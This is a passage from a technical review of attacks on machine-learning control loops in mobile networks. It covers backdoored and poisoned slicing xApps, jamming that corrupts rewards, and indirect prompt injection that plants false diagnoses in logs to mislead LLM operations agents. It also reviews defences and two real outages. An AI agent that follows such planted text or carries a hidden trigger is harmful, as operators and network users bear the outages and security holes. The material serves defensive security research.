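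The attacker tried to make the xApp connect as many phones as possible to the same large cell. When the attacker could alter the model's inputs directly, the coverage rate fell by 48% to 0.16 gigabits per second, below the simple rule's 0.2. Changing each input by about 6% of its maximum value was enough to cause this drop.

An attacker outside the controller can send radio interference that distorts the phones' measurements of signal strength, but this did less harm. Interference that changed each measurement by at most 9 decibels reduced the coverage rate by about 13% when the attacker knew the model and about 10% when the attacker used a substitute model. The strongest interference reduced it by up to 25%. Reaching every phone in an area would be difficult, so the researchers also tried distorting the measurements of only some phones, by up to 20 decibels. The coverage rate fell by 15%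 when 10 of the 50 phones were affected and by 22% when 20 were.

The network's total capacity stayed the same throughout, so an operator who watched only the total would see nothing wrong while the worst-served users lost up to half their speed. Random noise of the same size raised the simple rule's coverage rate, because phones spread more evenly over the cells, but lowered total capacity. This comparison somewhat favors the rule, since nobody designed the noise to mislead it.

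#### A backdoor in a slicing controller

Lacava and colleagues planted a backdoor in an xApp that divides a base station's capacity among three network slices. In their scenario, the attacker is a supplier who trains the model and sells it to the operator. This is plausible because training a good controller can cost more than an operator can afford. According to *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), this cost is driving a growing market in pre-trained xApps.

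The researchers trained the model on 73 hours of measurements from Colosseum and altered some of the observations and rewards. The trigger was a combination of 19 connected users and a particular report of the phones' spare transmission power. Both values lie within the normal range, so a simple range check would accept them. Neither occurs in the original data, so ordinary measurements are unlikely to set off the backdoor by accident. The trigger was meant to make the xApp give the mobile broadband slice 3 of the base station's 50 resource blocks (units of radio capacity), the smallest share available.

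The amount of poisoning mattered in both directions. The table gives the success rates of the better of two attack methods with this trigger.

| Share of observations poisoned | Trigger produces the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 90.4% |
| 10% | 91.6% |
| 25% | 1.2% |

Lacava and colleagues aren't sure why heavy poisoning failed. The model may have learned to choose the harmful action all the time, after which the attack stopped adding poison. An operator probably wouldn't deploy such a model. The other method, which changes rewards by a fixed amount, worked less than 1% of the time on average at every level of poisoning. These failures suggest that a supplier would need some trial and error, but one who controls the training can try as often as necessary.

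The researchers then installed the poisoned xApp on a controller that ran a live emulated network with one user device. Before the attack, the broadband slice had about 30 resource blocks on average. When the trigger began after 21 seconds, the slice dropped to 3 blocks and the device's throughput fell by 87% on average. The xApp occasionally gave the slice more blocks because about one trigger in ten failed.

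The amount of data waiting for the device also fell, by 50% on average, even though demand for the data hadn't dropped. The test used TCP, a protocol that makes senders slow down when a connection gets worse. A controller that estimates demand from waiting data could therefore underestimate the capacity the starved slice needs, even after the trigger is gone. The experiment didn't run long enough after an attack to test this.

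#### False lessons from a jammer

Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) studied recovery from attacks in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*. They simulated one cell with three slices: mobile broadband, low-latency services and connected machines. The controller's reward rises when it serves requests and falls when a slice misses its SLA. A jammer outside the network can't change the controller's inputs, but it can make transmissions fail. The controller then receives a low reward for a sound decision and may learn to avoid it.

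The jammer used a substitute controller to predict which slices would transmit, and measured its success by the failure notices that phones sent. It could disrupt 5 resource blocks at a time. The broadband slice needed all 5, while the low-latency and machine slices together needed only 4, so the jammer learned to attack those two. Both suffered severe service-level agreement (SLA) violations, while broadband remained almost unaffected in the steady state.

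After the jamming stopped, broadband recovered before the two main targets did. The controller's reward eventually returned to its normal level, so the attack didn't damage the controller permanently.

The harm in this simulation is hard to attribute to the controller's learning. The slices needed 9 blocks in total and the cell had 11, so the controller could serve all of them at once and had no scarce capacity to misallocate. A jammed request also counts as a failure under any controller, and the simulation didn't include a controller that doesn't learn for comparison.

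A single jammed request can also keep the low-latency slice in breach of its SLA for up to 20 time slots after the jamming ends, however good the controller's decisions are. The SLA requires 95% of the slice's requests over the last 20 slots to be served. The slice makes about eight requests in that time, so one failure leaves seven out of eight served, or 87.5%.

The simulated controller also keeps learning while it runs the network. According to Lacava and colleagues, O-RAN requires offline training before deployment and limits later learning to fine-tuning. Corrupted rewards would have less influence on a controller that follows those rules.

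### Did the loops amplify the attacks?

The table compares the experiments. In each one, the model's mistake changed how the network served its users, an effect that the offline tests of attack detectors could not show.

| Study and target | Attacker's position | Attacker's knowledge | Closed loop? | Model error | Network effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rogue Cell*: traffic steering | Operator of a dishonest cell | Substitute predictor and knowledge of the steering method | Yes, simulated cells with real controller software | Overrates the cell | 2.5 times as many users on the cell |
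| Gajjar and colleagues: interference xApp | Malicious xApp on the same controller | Victim's inputs and outputs | Yes, laboratory radios | Accuracy as low as 59.8% with the light substitute | More damaged data, lower throughput |
| Gajjar and colleagues: power-saving rApp | Malicious rApp on the same controller | Victim's inputs and outputs | Yes, emulator | Chosen action in up to 68.8% of attempts | Two of six capacity cells off at peak, sudden drop in throughput |
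| Balakrishnan and colleagues: connection management | Compromised xApp or radio interference | Full, or a substitute model | Partly, as each connection affected later ones | Sends phones to the same cell | Coverage rate down by up to 48% (inputs) or 25% (interference) |
| Lacava and colleagues: slicing | Model supplier, with a way to send the trigger | Full | Yes, emulator | Chosen action for about 90% of triggers | Throughput down 87% for one device |
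| Tashman and Cherkaoui: slicing | Jammer outside the network | Observed transmissions and a substitute controller | Yes, simulation | Learns from misleading rewards | Severe SLA violations, delayed recovery |

Even a large effect counts as amplification only if the loop's own actions add to it. If a poisoned xApp gives a slice 3 resource blocks for as long as the trigger lasts, the loop is only repeating the same wrong decision.

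The attack on the interference xApp shows the least about how errors feed back through a control loop. The xApp classifies each spectrogram independently, and the base station's choice of setting doesn't create or remove interference, so the next decision should be correct once the attack stops. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked a version that reads KPIs, including throughput and the base station's current setting. The xApp's decisions affect those values, so an error could affect its next input. But the network test seems to have used only the spectrogram version.

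The power-saving attack had wider effects. A false load reading for some cells led the rApp to switch off two of them, which also harmed users of a third cell. The next accurate measurement would show heavy load on that third cell, which should lead the rApp to switch the other two back on. An attacker who wants the damage to last must therefore keep falsifying the readings. The experiment does not show how long the loop would take to recover once the falsification stopped.

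*Rogue Cell* offers better evidence because the attack's effect accumulates over many handovers, and the false reports also hide the crowding that should end that effect. Tashman and Cherkaoui provide the most direct evidence on duration because they measured what happened after an attack ended, though the reservations above about their SLA window still apply.

These experiments compare an attacked network with a healthy one. To separate the harm caused by the first mistake from the harm added by feedback, researchers would also have to compare a loop that can keep acting on the false input with one that receives the same input but can act on it only once.

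### What carries over to end-to-end services

E2E service loops usually run on a slower cycle than xApps, so an attacker would have time to calculate a precise change for each input. Gajjar and colleagues lacked that time and had to use a universal perturbation instead. A wrong decision would also last longer. In a loop that runs every 100 milliseconds, the next decision can quickly replace it, but in one that runs every 15 minutes, the mistake stands until the next cycle. Gajjar and colleagues expect small changes to do cumulative damage in slow loops, but they infer this from the timing and didn't measure it.

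The slower cycle also gives the operator time to check a decision or ask a person to approve it, which no one could do within 100 milliseconds. Slowness can therefore favour the attacker or the defender, depending on how the operator uses that time.

Of these attacks, the one in *Rogue Cell* probably applies most directly to E2E loops. The transport partner in the earlier example, which overstates its spare capacity, is in much the same position as the dishonest cell. The partner could look for reports that lead E2E intelligence to send it more traffic, or less if it wanted to avoid the work. A detector like MARRS might do worse here because it learns what is normal by comparing cells, and an E2E loop may have only three or four domains to compare, each doing a different job.

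The connection-management attack left capacity unchanged, which suggests a similar weakness. If the radio domain sends only its total capacity or an average data rate, the E2E level could miss an attack that slows the worst-served users without changing the total.

A model for end-to-end (E2E) decisions could also contain a backdoor, but the attacker would have to choose a trigger that appears in domain-wide averages. Those averages would hide a trigger such as an exact count of users in one cell.

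The sizes of these effects don't generalize. An 87% loss for one device on an emulator with 50 resource blocks is little help in estimating the loss for a service that crosses three domains, each with its own control loops and limits.

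## What changes when language-model agents run the loop?

The models described so far take a fixed set of inputs, usually numbers, and return a forecast, a label or a choice from a short list. An agent built on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text, is much less restricted. It reads logs, alerts and fault tickets as text. It chooses among tools, such as a log search or a command line, and uses each result to decide what to do next. It can also write a command or a configuration that no engineer prepared.

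In the rerouting example, a conventional loop diagnoses the fault from the event and selects a ready-made workflow based on the diagnosis. An agent could start from the same event, fetch the VNF's logs, read an engineer's note about last week's maintenance, look up the topology and write a new configuration for the virtual switch. This helps with faults nobody foresaw, but it also lets a sentence in a log influence what happens to the network.

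LLMs are too slow for the fastest loops. *Agentic AI-RAN* (2026) places its LLM in O-RAN's non-real-time controller, where it adjusts network slice budgets every few minutes, and uses smaller controllers for the quick decisions. Agents therefore fit best in rApps and end-to-end service loops.

### How a log entry can mislead an agent

An LLM receives its instructions and the data it should analyse as one stream of text, and it can confuse the two. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in material the model will read later, such as a web page, a ticket or a log.

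Attackers can easily get text into logs because software often records failed requests together with whatever the sender typed. If someone enters a username that doesn't exist, the name may end up in an error log. The attacker hasn't tampered with anything, so an integrity check would pass.

The planted text can instruct the model to drop its task, or give it false evidence that leads it to the wrong conclusion while it carries on with the task. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested several versions on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, using synthetic security logs. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never made the model label a malicious entry as benign. False claims that security staff had already cleared the entry succeeded 68% of the time when the model had no defences.

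Summaries were easier to corrupt than labels. When the planted text imitated the end of the log followed by a finished verdict, 96% of the summaries left out the attack or played it down. Restricting the model to prepared sentences reduced this to 38% but didn't eliminate it, because the model still read the planted text before choosing a sentence. The model had no tools, so these attacks could mislead an analyst but not change a system directly.

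Numerical telemetry can also carry text. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) considers an attacker who can't alter any reading but controls the text label that names a reading's source. An operator who gives an agent only performance counters might still pass along a device name that an outsider chose.

### The "AI Oops" study

In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such an agent can also choose repairs. They studied AIOps, the use of AI to detect, diagnose and repair faults, in web applications rather than telecom networks.

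The attacker could use only the application's public interface and didn't know which agent or LLM the operator used or which inputs the application logged. The attacker sent many faulty requests that contained a short text. Some of the resulting error records included the text, and the errors set off the alert that started the agent's investigation.

The text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and recommended a repair that would add an untrusted software source, return a service to an older version with known security holes, or weaken a security setting. If the operator or the agent made the repair, the attacker could exploit the weakened system.

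The researchers used three test applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. With the three kinds of repair, this made 36 combinations, and they ran each one five times. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer matched the repair the attacker wanted. Another LLM judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in its judgments when they checked 20 of the 180 runs by hand.

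The attack succeeded in 90% of the runs overall, with 97% on the social network and 82% on the hotel service. On the hotel service, the attacker's text could appear only in recorded web addresses, which garbled it. The attack also worked in 11 of 15 further runs where the agents inspected the system on a schedule, without an alert.

Some agents made the false diagnosis more convincing by looking up details of the system, such as the exact version of the web server, and adding them to the attacker's explanation. An engineer reviewing the proposal would then find accurate facts in it that no outsider should know. The study didn't test whether engineers would approve such repairs, but this behaviour suggests that approval gives less protection when the reviewer sees only the agent's account.

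#### Why filters missed the text

Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard prompt injections, which ordered the agent to do something else. All ten failed, even in the setting that had been easiest to attack. The agent recognised an attack in about half of these runs and ignored the injected text in most of the others.

The false diagnosis supplied the cause and repair the agent was looking for and didn't order it to abandon its task, so filters designed to catch attempts to override a model's instructions had little to detect. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every planted text, and a research system called DataSentinel missed 85%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean data, so an operator who tested them only on normal logs and familiar injections might have thought they worked well.

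#### Removing the outsider's text

The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text that outsiders could have written, without trying to judge whether it is malicious. Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a harmless marker through every public input it can find and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can insert text wherever the marker turns up. AIOpsShield then builds a template for that kind of record and replaces the outsider's part with a neutral label, such as "User#12", before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers keep access to the original records.

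With AIOpsShield in place, none of the attacks succeeded, and the agent remained about as useful. On 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times without an attack, it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it.

However, the attack test favoured the defence. AIOpsShield finds the inputs to protect with the same software the attack uses to find inputs to exploit, so both were likely to find the same ones. An attacker who discovered another route into the logs could get past the defence. It can also fail on records too irregular for a template, and it can't stop an attacker who supplies a malicious tool or corrupts another source the agent reads.

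The defence also relies on the repair not depending on the outsider's words. This is usually true of a mistyped username but not of a fault ticket, where the customer's description may be the main evidence. If the defence replaced that description with a label, the agent would have little left to investigate.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) proposes a less drastic treatment for cloud logs. It separates the fields that the provider generates from those the client supplies, then shortens and marks the client's text instead of removing it. This would preserve a customer's description, but the agent would still read text that an attacker may have written.

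### What carries over to telecom networks?

The attack needs an agent that reads text written by outsiders and can influence repairs. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research up to August 2026 on language-model agents in network and IT operations. The review found 13 working systems among 185 sources. Eight could only read and analyse data, and five could propose changes or make limited ones. None of the studies tested a complete chain of proposal, independent check, execution and rollback.

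An attack on most of these systems would therefore produce a false diagnosis rather than change the network. Bilal and colleagues note that their review may miss more advanced agents that operators haven't described publicly.

Outsiders probably get text into telecom telemetry less often than into a web application's logs, because much radio telemetry consists of numbers, which gives them fewer chances to insert a sentence from a phone. But the customer storefronts at the E2E level are web applications, and fault tickets are text, so the "AI Oops" attack should carry over most easily to those two.

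*Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN* (2026) warns that a successful injection at the edge of a network could spread across radio, transport and core if agents in all three exchange information through a common protocol. The paper argues this from the design and does not test it.

#### A test with network tickets and logs

The closest experiment is *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026). In each of its 130 scenarios, an agent receives an operator's task and a piece of text, such as a ticket, alert, log or chat message. The agent then chooses one of six simulated tools, which range from fetching logs to changing a configuration. In 80 scenarios the text contains an attack. Half of these attacks are obvious, such as an order to skip approval, and half are more plausible, such as a claim that a manager has already approved the change.

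The tests used three small models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of the attacks. The table shows how the defences changed this rate and whether the agents could still carry out changes that had genuine approval.

| Defence | Unsafe actions, obvious attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
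| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions for the agent | 13.5% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model, without the text | 5% | 15% | Not tested |
| Ban on configuration changes | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| Automatic check against approval records | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The ban blocked every legitimate change but still let agents look up the network's topology when an attacker wanted that information.

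The automatic check worked because it didn't depend on the model's judgement. Before a configuration change, ordinary software looked in a separate record for an approval that matched the tool, the device, the exact change and the maintenance window. A ticket that merely claimed approval had no effect on the check. The perfect score is largely a result of the test's design, since no attack came with a valid approval record and the attacker couldn't alter the records.

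This kind of check suits planned maintenance better than a closed loop. When an agent composes a repair for a fault that began two minutes ago, the repair has no approval record. The operator must either wait for a person to approve it or write a rule that approves certain repairs in advance.

The choice of model also mattered. Obvious attacks often succeeded against these small models, whereas instructions to switch tasks failed every time against GPT-4o in the "AI Oops" study. *AgentxGCore* (2026), which tested agents in a mobile core network, recommends local models because remote ones receive sensitive network data. An operator who follows this advice by running a small model may protect its data but lose some resistance to injection.

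*AgentxGCore* also found that different models made different decisions. It warns that an agent with full control could keep switching network functions on and off, interrupting users' sessions. This could happen without an attacker, though an attacker could try to provoke it, as in the Yo-Yo attack.

#### Messages between agents

Several agents may divide the work, for example one per domain. *LLM-Powered Agentic AI for 5G/6G Networks* (2026) cites a test in which direct prompt injection succeeded against 41.2% of models, while malicious content sent by another agent succeeded against 82.4%. The survey attributes the difference to safety training that makes models cautious about people's requests but not about other agents' messages.

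*Agents That Model Agents* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and Bennis, 2026) points out that an authenticated message from another agent can still be wrong. If a transport agent has accepted a false diagnosis from a log, it may pass the diagnosis on to the E2E agent in its own words. A filter at the E2E level would then receive none of the original text.

There is still little evidence from telecom networks themselves. *6G Needs Agents* (2026) calls for security tests designed for telecom agents, covering prompt injection and partly corrupted telemetry. *NetInjectBench* is a start, but it uses invented scenarios and each ends after a single action, so it can't show whether an agent would notice its mistake in the next cycle or make it worse.

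### Confining the agent to a fixed list of actions

An operator can accept that an agent will sometimes be misled and limit what it can do. Mayhoub and colleagues describe an O-RAN design in which the LLM turns an operator's intent into a formal contract. After the contract passes validation, fixed rApps and xApps carry it out, so the LLM never issues a radio command itself. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) tested a more cautious version on a 5G test network with real hardware. Its agent diagnosed cases where phones kept switching back and forth between cells and proposed small configuration changes, which an operator had to approve.

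Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, built such a system for responding to security alerts on computers. The agent can choose from only six actions: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable a user or run a script that the management system has prepared. It names the action and the target but doesn't write the command.

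The management software then checks that the action is on the list and that the target has the right form, such as a valid network address. It fills in a prepared command and scans the result for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who misleads the agent can therefore influence which action and target it picks, but can't make it compose a new command. The repairs in the "AI Oops" study would be impossible here unless the operator had prepared a script for them.

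The researchers fed the system 54 alerts from three simulated attacks, and the agent proposed 41 actions. It correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. Once it proposed stopping a process but took the target from the wrong field, and the format check would have rejected that action. In the other four cases the attacker was using a stolen account, and the agent proposed blocking the address instead of disabling the account.

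None of the 41 actions took effect, because every one needed manual approval during the test. Without approval, the four wrong choices would probably have gone through, since blocking a valid address is on the list. They would have done little damage, but the attacker could still have used the stolen account from another address.

A fixed list limits the kinds of action an agent can take, but it doesn't ensure that an action is right for the situation. This matters more in a telecom network, where ordinary actions can do serious harm. An operator's list would include switching off a spare cell, moving traffic to another link and reducing a function's capacity. In the power-saving experiment described earlier, the false input caused an outage of two busy cells through an action the rApp was allowed to take. The operator would also need to limit the action itself, for example by capping how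 many cells the agent may switch off at once.

Koutidis and colleagues added a filter that uses extra LLM calls to screen the inputs and outputs of the agent's model. It raised the share of malicious inputs caught from 25% to 94.5% and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 normal log lines. Most of the malicious inputs came from collections of prompts that ask a model for harmful content, which the researchers placed inside log entries. The attack that got past the filters in the "AI Oops" study used plausible repair advice instead, so the 94.5% may not apply to it.

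The filter also raised the median response time from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. That is too slow for an xApp but not for a service loop that runs every 15 minutes. When a small model selected which inputs got the full check, the median fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the malicious inputs. The tests covered computers and web servers, not industrial or telecom equipment.

### Do more capable models solve the problem?

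More capable models resist these attacks better. In the "AI Oops" study, attacks succeeded 96% of the time against GPT-4o and 84% against the newer GPT-4.1. Pasquini and colleagues explain that the planted text often looked out of place, because error logs don't normally contain repair advice, and that GPT-4.1 detected this more often. Both models are now well behind the best available, so the study's 90% figure is weak evidence of how vulnerable an agent built on a current model would be.

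*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports much lower attack success rates from a public competition with 13 leading models. Participants made 272,000 attempts to trigger a harmful action and hide it from the user. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A 0.5% success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance, about 140 attempts would give a 50% chance of at least one success. Someone attacking a network loop would probably learn less from each failure than a contestant does, and a long series of attempts might attract attention. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the organisers had repeated the competition several times by August 2026, and several AI developers are now sponsoring a further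 prize contest on the same problem, so they evidently don't regard it as solved.

A high average score also does not rule out the numerical evasion described earlier. In *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control*, Alizadeh, Namyar and colleagues (2026) studied an LLM-based system that distributes traffic over a network's links and is more than 99.5% accurate on its test data. They found valid traffic patterns for which the system carried less traffic than the best possible routing would. The difference was 57.5% of the network's total link capacity, or 15.4% when the traffic had to stay within the volumes seen in training.

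Agents can also miss available evidence. In Wang, Li and colleagues' *APTInvestBench* (2026), agents using 11 different LLMs investigated simulated break-ins. On average, they retrieved enough evidence for only 44.3% of the attack steps that could be proved from the logs. Better models may close this gap, since the missing evidence was in the logs.

Language-model agents can't tell an attack from a fault when the evidence is missing. *HunterAgent* (2026), a system that reconstructs attacks from altered logs, explicitly assumes that at least one independent source of telemetry remains outside the attacker's control. Without such a source, a careful forgery can look exactly like a real fault, and even a very capable model faces the same limit as the detectors discussed earlier.

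Suppose an agent receives 1,000 reports of silent VNFs in a year, of which 990 are real and 10 are fake, and nothing in the records distinguishes them. If it repairs every reported fault, it is right 99% of the time and the attacker succeeds ten times. If it refuses to act on such reports, the attacker fails but 990 real faults go unrepaired. A direct test of the VNF can identify the fake reports, provided the attacker can't falsify the result, but better reasoning about the same records can't. A more capable agent may be more likely to run that test, if the operator has given it the means.

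## How likely are such attacks on operating networks?

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker misleading a machine learning model in a telecom operator's management loop. Researchers carried out the attacks described so far in simulators, in laboratories and on recorded data. Their likelihood on an operating network depends on who could mount them, what the attacker would gain and whether there is an easier way to gain it.

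### What the absence of cases can show

Few such attacks are on record outside telecoms either. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems. They found no incident that stemmed from an input crafted for evasion.

However, people do attack models for large sums of money. ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI run by the research organisation MITRE, includes an attack on a tax authority's face recognition system that caused losses of over $77 million. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews alleged real-world attacks, mainly from ATLAS, and finds recurring problems with them. Some would not have given a real attacker what they wanted. Others were run by academics without malice, and it is unclear who would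 use them maliciously.

The absence of reported attacks on telecom networks has several possible explanations besides a lack of attackers. Until recently, operators let loops act alone only on selected tasks, so there was little to attack. Outsiders also know little about the models in use. Several operators interviewed for *Wild Networks* (Apruzzese, Vladimirov and colleagues, 2022) confirmed that non-disclosure agreements covered their ML systems for 5G. An operator may also never recognise an attack. If a tenant's fake load spoils a forecast, the engineers see only a bad forecast, which models also produce when no one is attacking them.

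Suppose, for illustration, that operators recognise one in five such attacks and publish one in ten of those they recognise. The public then learns of 2% of attacks. The chance that none has become public is about 67% after 20 attacks (0.98²⁰) and about 2% after 200. A lack of public reports is therefore much more likely after a few dozen attacks than after hundreds. It is also stronger evidence against highly disruptive attacks than against small ones, because engineers investigate a national outage thoroughly but may never suspect a partner that slightly exaggerates its spare capacity.

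### Two accidents in production systems

Accidents can show what automation does with a false input outside the laboratory, though not how often attacks happen. Two large outages in late 2025 are useful examples because both companies published detailed accounts, although neither company runs a mobile network.

#### Cloudflare's feature file

Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. One of its ML models scores every request for signs that it came from a bot, and customers can use the scores to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its input features. Cloudflare's software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network, because bots change their tactics quickly.

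According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025. The query that builds the model's feature file then began to return duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, so the software failed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages from 11:28.

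The engineers were updating the database gradually, so each rebuild produced a good or a bad file depending on which part of the database ran the query. The network recovered and failed again several times. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well. The team first suspected a large denial-of-service attack and was not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. They stopped the rebuilds at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30, and all services worked again by 17:06.

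Automation carried this error from one faulty query result to the whole network within minutes. Feedback did not make it worse, because a bad file did not affect the next one. At first, the next good file corrected a bad one, just as the next good reading corrects a single false reading in the scaling example. Once every part of the database had the new permissions, the error persisted, like the stuck reading in that example.

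A less visible failure comes closer to what an attacker might want. Some customers were still on an older version of the routing software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. No error page revealed that the model's output was wrong, and customers' automatic rules to block bots, where they had them, would have turned away many legitimate visitors.

The engineers first suspected an attack, and even with full access to their own systems, they took about two hours to trace the problem to a faulty file. Engineers could just as easily make the opposite mistake and record a successful attack as a software fault, which may help explain the lack of known telecom cases.

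#### AWS's health checks

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involved automation, but AWS doesn't mention any ML. It began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 with the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory that programs use to find a service's address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program plans which addresses each service should have, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan because it was out of date.

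This removed every address in the Northern Virginia region for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. It also left the records in a state that the automation couldn't repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand. They had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m.

A second failure, during the recovery, is the better example of amplification. AWS was starting new virtual servers faster than it could send them their network settings. The system that checks the health of load balancers, which spread traffic over many servers, began using some of the new servers before those settings arrived. Its checks then failed even where the equipment was healthy. The automation removed that equipment from service and returned it when the next check succeeded.

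This switching back and forth put more load on the checking system, which slowed down. The delays triggered another automatic response, which took whole groups of equipment out of service. Customers whose remaining equipment couldn't carry the load had connection errors. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers switched off the automatic response at 9:36 a.m. This brought the healthy equipment back into service and ended the errors.

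In the AWS case, a false measurement led to an action that made later measurements worse. The loop in the fake-fault example could fail in the same way. The AWS case confirms that such feedback can occur in a mature system designed for resilience, but it does not show how often. Public accounts overrepresent failures because nobody publishes a report when a loop corrects a false reading. The case also does not show that an outsider could have caused the failed checks on purpose.

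### Reasons to expect simpler attacks

Someone who has broken into a management system can often change the network directly. An intruder who can switch off a cell has little reason to spend weeks preparing a false measurement that might cause a model to do it. Yet several of the experiments assume this kind of access. The malicious xApp in Gajjar and colleagues' test could write to its victim's data, and the attacker in Manca and colleagues' test could forge control messages inside the core.

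*Wild Networks* argues that the model in a 5G network sits inside a protected component, and that its outputs may be visible only from inside the network. It therefore concludes that the white-box and black-box attacks in earlier research are possible but would need an insider or a long and expensive campaign.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that operators don't build attack detectors for outsiders to query. It considers simple, blind changes to traffic the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) judges evasion especially impractical against detectors that change over time. Retraining can make an attacker's copy of the model outdated, but poisoning depends on retraining.

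There is also some evidence of what attackers actually do. A security company gave Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues data from its detector for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that have been known for decades.

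That sample can't settle the question because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about, which excluded any page that fooled it completely. The researchers say they can't yet prove that real attackers compute gradients.

They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries doesn't reflect people's time, which may be the largest cost. Of 88 papers on attacks against ML at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars. Such research can show that an attack works, but not whether anyone would pay to carry it out.

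A working system also contains more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, another of their cases, has several layers that mix ML with other techniques. The first layers stop large-scale attacks such as repeated probing, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The final decision is also delayed. An attacker has to get past every layer and learns little from a failure. A network loop with policies, priorities and a coordination service between the model and the action would present a similar obstacle.

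Most incidents that organisations report are still ordinary break-ins. According to the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as described in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote service, misusing a valid account or sending phishing messages. Because these methods are available, most criminals have no need to study a forecasting model.

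### Attackers who need no break-in

The objection about access is much weaker when the attacker can use permitted inputs. *Wild Networks* defines a "myopic" attacker, who controls only their own devices and knows roughly which features the network uses. This attacker sees neither the model nor its outputs and guesses what to change. In tests on six ML prototypes for 5G, using public datasets, five performed worse under attack.

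In one test, a model divided transmission power among 20 phones based on the locations they reported. When one phone reported being further from its base station than it was, its spectral efficiency (the amount of data carried per unit of radio spectrum) rose by about 3%, while that of other phones in the cell fell by between 3% and 20%. The model gave the right answer for the location it received, so a defence that looks for model errors would find none.

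Two more tests used models that predict the quality of a phone's radio connection. The first model, which relied on other measurements, did clearly worse when a phone reported a false signal strength, but was unaffected when the phone changed only its number of packets or bytes. The second model learned continuously from the phone's own quality reports. One false report a minute, about 1% of the data, caused a lasting rise in its errors because each false report influenced many later predictions.

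One poisoning test targeted a model that separates active traffic, such as web browsing, from background traffic, so that the network can treat them differently. The attacker owned six devices, about 5% of those on the network, and made them send extra packets or useless data. Errors across the network increased only when at least half of these devices' training records came from the altered traffic. When the attacker instead tried to make the trained model misclassify traffic, three of the devices had a large effect and the other three had very little. An attacker who has to guess can't know in advance which devices will work, but can buy extra subscriptions cheaply.

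The attacker could not affect the sixth model's decisions, because that model assigns traffic to network slices using indicators that only the operator can set, such as the permitted packet delay. An operator's exposure to this kind of attacker therefore depends heavily on which inputs it chooses for its models.

These were offline tests of prototypes, and no loop acted on the results. But the operators the researchers interviewed accepted that the attacks were feasible and a threat to take into account. The motives are less convincing, since a gain of 3% is hardly worth the effort of falsifying a phone's location. The paper suggests that customers could complain about the degraded service, and the operator could then owe SLA penalties. That would suit someone who wants to harm the operator, but most of the harm brings the attacker no income.

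#### Partners and tenants

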